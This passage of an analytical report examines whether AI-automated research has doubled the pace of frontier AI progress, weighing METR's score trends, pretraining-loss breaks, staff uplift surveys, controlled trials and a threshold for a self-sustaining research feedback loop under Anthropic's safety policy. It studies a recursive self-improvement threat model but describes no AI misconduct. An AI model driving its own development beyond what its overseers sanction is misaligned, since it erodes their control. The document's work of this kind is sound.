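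Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 is the best reason to keep the jump as an explanation, because it suggests a larger model and not just better algorithms. METR could still be right that compute growth had not sped up if Mythos Preview was on the long-run compute trend and the Opus models were below it.

Mythos Preview's help with research doesn't easily explain the date of the slope change. The fitted slope changes as soon as Mythos Preview arrives, but its help could have improved only later models. If AI help caused a change at that date, it would have had to come from an earlier model, such as Opus 4.5. Moving the change to ten weeks after staff got an early version of Mythos Preview gives a slope ratio of 1.69, almost the same as before, and the scores can't determine which date is right.

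Anthropic's recent trend is even steeper without the Mythos class. The smaller models gain 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos models gain 27 to 29. The two rates can't both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. A likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic trains smaller models on the output of larger ones, which lets them catch up quickly for a while. Including the smaller models in a single trend could therefore make lasting progress look faster than it is.

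From this, dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached about 2 times. Several straight stretches, each steeper than the last, would amount to superexponential growth. A research feedback loop would produce that pattern, but so would a series of unrelated improvements. The most recent stretch also contains very few models.

### A later break at OpenAI

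Two weeks after METR's report, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which gave another way to look for AI-driven acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It is measured before reinforcement learning, so reasoning training can't directly explain a change in it.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

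If this reflects a real acceleration of research, OpenAI has sped up twice, contrary to the pattern of one break at each company. It would also answer part of nostalgebraist's argument, because the missing second speed-up would have come late. But the test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the result may reflect progress in coding more than progress in general.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released the results of two years of research together in a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026. OpenAI had also built up compute for larger runs. Five or six months passed between Spud and the pretrained model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a run of the usual three or four months. On this view, human research and delayed scaling are enough to explain the faster progress, and anyone who credits AI has to show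 that they are not.

Two years of delayed progress at the old rate would lower log-perplexity by 0.044, much less than the 0.117 from nine months at the new rate. But the old rate includes the years when pretraining had stalled, so it probably understates what OpenAI could have achieved. The timing also favours gw's explanation for the start of the break. If Spud's training run took three or four months, OpenAI must have settled most of its methods in 2025, before its strongest agents existed. The explanation is less certain for later models.

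Composite scores don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from a Swedish news site, reports a hypothesis that METR researchers put forward on 5 December to explain this. The hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, so a model could improve greatly at predicting text without gaining as much from extra reasoning. METR has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research. If it is right, neither the loss nor the ECI alone is a reliable record of how fast research is progressing.

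Anthropic's pretraining loss could provide a more direct test of the delayed-reasoning explanation. If reinforcement learning caused the whole acceleration since October 2025, the loss should have kept falling at its old rate. If the loss also fell faster, something must have improved pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, so outsiders can now compare its timing with the AECI's. Even a clear bend would not show that AI caused it, since larger training runs and human research also lower the loss.

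*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures on its own research as evidence against the claim that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace. OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools and AI-generated text has risen about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. If AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a large effect too, because its models are not far behind. The objection is reasonable, but the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress. A shortage of compute could keep that number flat even if AI helped researchers choose better experiments or run the same ones with fewer mistakes.

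### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

The cause of faster progress matters for Anthropic's safety policy as well as for forecasts. Progress meets the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration if its pace doubles and the doubling is plausibly due to AI automating research. The version that took effect in July 2026 counts a doubling that Anthropic has observed or expects.

Anthropic's published estimate in August was below this level. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its risk report that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into the company's production software, and that AI had made internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

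METR also saw a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, according to Brinsa. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it had plausibly exceeded a factor of 2 overall. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR (2026) had already asked Anthropic, in its review of the February risk report, to report more indicators that would reveal changes early.

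METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. These conclusions are compatible because AI could double the pace of research well before it could do the research without people.

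By early November, Anthropic had moved closer to that position, stating in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met it. Because an expected doubling also counts, a company could meet the threshold before a doubling appears in the scores.

The answer depends partly on how much of the doubling AI has to account for. If overall progress is twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. With the measured ratio of 1.9, the figure is about 1.7, which is how Lifland and colleagues read METR's result. Both figures fall short if AI alone must double the pace. With an 80% share, that would require overall progress to be 2.25 times as fast, which is well within the range METR considers possible. If the policy requires only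 that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible main cause, METR's central estimate is already at the threshold.

METR's ratio also depends on the rate it used for comparison, which was the average from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy refers instead to the fastest rate that Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI, and a faster comparison rate would lower the ratio. Anthropic's August statement compared the current pace of research with what it would be now without AI. Suppose progress used to be 15 points a year and is now 24, but would have slowed to 12 without AI. Then AI has doubled the current pace, but progress is only 1.6 times as fast as it used to be.

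Anthropic did not immediately comment on METR's report when the Associated Press asked. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Other observers disagreed more about how surprising the result was than about its importance. Cotra called it the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz was not surprised, partly because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. He also repeated the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the evidence it withheld.

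## Whether the reported speed-up of researchers fits the speed-up in scores

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than that, because their work is only one input to progress. We can calculate the speed-up this would require and compare it with estimates from staff, surveys and experiments. If the real speed-up is clearly too small, something other than AI must explain much of the acceleration. A match is weaker evidence, since extra compute could still be the reason for faster progress at a company with very productive researchers.

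### How much faster researchers would have to work

In Cotra's calculation, AI speeds up only the algorithms, and training compute keeps growing at its usual pace. Then

overall speed-up = s × a + (1 − s)

where s is the share of progress that normally comes from algorithms and a is the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up. To double overall progress, a has to be 3 if algorithms supply half of it, or 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may have caused less than the whole doubling.

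To get from algorithmic progress to researcher uplift, Cotra multiplies labour and compute for experiments, as Tadepalli does. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function:

a = (researcher uplift)^w × (extra compute for experiments)^(1 − w)

Here w is the weight of labour, and extra compute is compute beyond the old trend. If labour and compute have equal weight and there is no extra compute, the uplift must be a squared, or 4 to 9.

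Other weights give very different answers. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses a labour weight of 0.55 but describes 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible.

| Weight of labour | Algorithms supply two-thirds of progress | Algorithms supply half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 9 |
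| 0.3 | 21 | 39 |

*Researcher uplift needed to double overall progress, with no extra compute for experiments.*

Anthropic's April system card put the uplift needed to double progress at roughly ten times what it observed, or about 40-fold. That would fit a labour weight of 0.25 to 0.3. Redwood Research expects a true 40-fold uplift to speed up progress by much more than that, and its own weights imply a factor of about 5. Redwood suggests that Anthropic may have treated its survey results as a rough impression rather than a real measure of uplift.

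In all these calculations, an uplift of 10 means that researchers think, read, code and discuss ten times as fast. Ten times as many researchers would help much less, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

### If compute is hard to replace

A Cobb–Douglas function has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so more labour can always partly make up for a shortage of compute. To see how other values change the answer, suppose that labour and compute have equal weights and algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast:

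| Elasticity of substitution | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 6.3 |
| 0.7 | 12 |
| 0.5 | Impossible |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could only double algorithmic progress. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of this elasticity are 2.58 and effectively zero. If the lower one is right, AI help for researchers can't have caused the acceleration unless it also reduced the compute that experiments need.

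Extra compute would lower the necessary uplift. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, doubling the compute for experiments relative to its old trend would cut that uplift from 6.3 to 3.1.

### Harder ideas raise the requirement

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore raises the estimate of the necessary uplift to about 10, but says it could be substantially higher or lower.

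The size of this correction depends on how long the speed-up has lasted. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, and research effort has to grow in proportion to efficiency to keep the percentage growth rate steady. After six weeks at 2.5 times the old pace, algorithms would be 23% ahead of their old path. With equal weights, the necessary uplift would have risen from 6.3 to 9.4. After three months it would be 14, and it would keep doubling every two and a half months while the faster pace lasted. Cotra's figure of 10 therefore fits a speed-up that began recently, or ideas that become harder to find more slowly than assumed here.

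### Eight times as much code

The best-documented sign of faster work is the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merge. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, lines of code merged per engineer per day held steady from 2021 to 2024 and had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

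METR's Thomas Kwa estimated the researcher uplift that this would imply. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb–Douglas function gives

uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.8

The uplift is between 2.75 and 3.1 whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend much more time on other tasks once coding becomes fast, so AI must have sped up coding about 23-fold for total output to rise eightfold. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on code, and a fourfold speed-up is enough.

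The uplift depends more on the share of time spent coding. Kwa chose 50% as a reasonable middle value, but 30% would give an uplift of 1.9 and 70% would give 4.3.

The new code may also be worth less per line. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to 2.3–2.7. AI also tends to write longer code for the same function. In an early METR trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for both effects lowers the uplift to about 2. Researchers also write tools they would not have bothered with before, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. If half of the remaining code were worthless, the simple formula would give 1.5.

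The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI does not help with reading, planning or analysis. A 1.3-fold speed-up on such work would raise the uplift from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

The eightfold figure is also from the second quarter, several months before METR's assessment. Code per person had been 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter. If it had kept growing at the same quarterly rate, it would have reached about 15 times the old level by the fourth quarter, and the square-root rule would give an uplift of 3.9.

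More code doesn't help if nobody has time to check it, and Anthropic says that human review has become a new bottleneck. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that in August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, which makes it less likely that the increase came from hiring more productive people.

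### What staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, staff were estimating a factor of about 12, according to informal self-reports that Cotra cites.

Cotra is surprised by how well this matches the necessary uplift of about 10. But the requirement could easily be half or twice as large, and people may not mean the same thing by uplift. Someone who would need four weeks to do this week's work without AI might report a factor of 4. But without AI they would have skipped the least useful tasks, so the real loss would be smaller. The Anthropic poll was meant to avoid this problem by asking about projects that people would have worked on regardless. Redwood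 Research still thought a real fourfold uplift very unlikely in April, and its own low-confidence guess was 1.55.

In a larger survey, the reported gain depended on the wording of the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2. METR considers value closer to what matters for research progress.

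If the same gap between speed and value applied at Anthropic, a reported 4 would mean an uplift of about 1.9 to 2.7, and a reported 12 would mean 5.6 to 8. The lower range happens to contain Kwa's estimate for the spring. But we don't know whether the staff who said 12 were thinking of speed or value.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know its research on how people misjudge AI's help, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined the answers of seven people who gave a factor of 10 or more on at least two questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

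The survey could also understate the uplift at Anthropic. Most respondents didn't have access to Anthropic's strongest models, and 37% were academics or PhD students. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may not represent technical workers in general.

### What controlled trials found

Trials can measure a speed-up without relying on people's impressions, but they have become harder to run. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced open-source developers had chosen. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

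METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, developers from the first trial now took 18% less time (1.22 times as fast), and new recruits took 4% less (1.04 times as fast). Both 95% intervals include no effect, and the interval for the returning developers also includes a 1.6-fold speed-up.

METR thinks these results are probably too low because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. When developers ran several agents at once, it was hard to tell how long each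 task had taken.

The trials also measured people outside the AI companies who used 2025 models. The results are good evidence that self-reports can be badly wrong, but weak evidence about uplift at Anthropic in October 2026.

### Comparing the estimates with the requirement

The next table converts each estimate into an overall speed-up, using Redwood Research's labour weight of 0.55 and assuming that two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms.

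| Evidence | Researcher uplift | Implied overall speed-up | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, late 2025 | 1.04–1.22 | 1.0–1.1 | Too low |
| METR's survey, value of work, early 2026 | 1.4–2 | 1.1–1.3 | Too high for respondents, perhaps too low for Anthropic |
| Redwood Research's guess, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.2 | Unclear |
| Kwa's inference from code, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 | Unclear |
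| Anthropic's staff poll, March 2026 | 4 | 1.8 | Too high |
| Informal staff reports, October 2026 | 12 | 2.9 | Too high |

*The conversion leaves out extra compute and the effect of ideas getting harder to find.*

METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's scores, of which AI would account for a factor of about 1.7. On the same assumptions, AI would have to speed up researchers 3.7-fold to have that effect. Kwa's estimate for the spring is below that, but extrapolating the growth in code to the fourth quarter gives a speed-up that is just large enough. The speed-up that staff reported in October would be large enough even if they had overstated it threefold.

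An AI-caused acceleration passes this check if labour matters about as much as compute and ideas haven't yet become much harder to find. It can fail under other plausible assumptions. For example, if the weight of labour is 0.3, even a true fourfold uplift speeds up overall progress only 1.3-fold. And if six months of faster progress had doubled the necessary uplift, only the uplift reported by staff would be large enough.

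Self-reported uplift also seems to have risen too slowly to explain a lasting doubling in the pace of progress. It rose from 4 to 12 in seven months, doubling every 4.4 months, while the earlier calculation required it to double every 2.5 months. The pace may have reached twice its old level only recently, or extra compute may have supplied part of the speed-up.

### The 15% threshold for a self-sustaining loop

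AI could double the pace of research without making the acceleration self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the threshold condition as a product of three factors:

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The last factor is 6.5 ECI points for a 2.72-fold improvement in algorithms. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means one more ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

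With a return of 1, after an improvement that makes algorithms 2.72 times as efficient, the next improvement of the same size takes 2.72 times as much effort. The loop neither speeds up nor slows down if the 6.5 points gained multiply research effort by 2.72, an increase of about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual response by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside the first version of the coding agent Claude Code, to Claude Opus 4.8. The newer model scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave no uplift at the time of the older model and a fourfold uplift, the figure from Anthropic's March poll, by the time of the newer one. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points.

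This figure is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues accept that staff very likely overestimated their uplift. The poll was also about Mythos Preview, which scores above Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's index, so the gain should be spread over more points. The 15% threshold applies to all research effort, including compute. With a labour weight of 0.55, a fourfold uplift raises total effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

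The later reports from Anthropic don't clearly raise the estimate. Staff's estimate of their uplift tripled between March and October, but the AECI also rose by about 16 points between Mythos Preview's first internal use and October. A threefold increase over 16 points is about 7% per point, slightly less than before. If the true uplift instead rose from Redwood Research's 1.55 to Cotra's 10, the increase would be 12% per point for labour and about 6% for total effort.

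The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the return to research. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%. But inputs may have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they didn't know how much of the research budget it represented. Including it would lower the return and raise the threshold.

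The best guess is still that the loop isn't self-sustaining, but the comparison can't rule out that it is. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the response to grow as models improve, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### What companies could publish

Companies already have, or could collect, most of the missing numbers. This list combines requests by Cunningham and colleagues with data that would improve Kwa's estimate.

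| Unpublished figure | What it would help to determine |
|---|---|
| Compute for experiments over time, and its share of research spending | The weight of labour, and how much of the acceleration came from extra compute |
| Spending on AI models that do research work | Growth in total research effort |
| Training compute of models since 2024 | The pace of algorithmic progress, and its share of overall progress |
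| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Growth in human labour |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution |
| Research output of staff given stronger or weaker models | Uplift per ECI point |
| How researchers divide their time, and how much AI-written code is redundant | The uplift that a rise in code implies |

Anthropic already publishes the share of its AI research that AI carries out, but this share doesn't measure uplift. The figure for August was 26%. If AI took over that much of the work and gave no help with the rest, people would get 1.35 times as much done. The uplift could be far higher if AI also helped with the other 74%.

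Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive way to learn how well labour can replace compute, which is to ask a company's managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. However, a doubling may be too small to give a clear answer. With equal weights, doubling the researchers would raise progress by 41% if the elasticity of substitution is 1 and by 33% if it is 0.5, and managers could hardly guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With ten times the researchers, progress would be 3.2 times as fast if the elasticity is 1 and 1.8 times as fast if it is 0.5. A company could also test substitution directly by randomly assigning teams different amounts of AI labour and compute.

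The two most decisive figures would be the growth in compute for experiments since 2024 and a measurement of uplift that doesn't rely on people's impressions. If that compute had stayed on its old trend and labour had a weight of 0.55, an uplift of 2 would explain less than a third of a doubling in overall progress, while an uplift of 5.3 would explain all of it.
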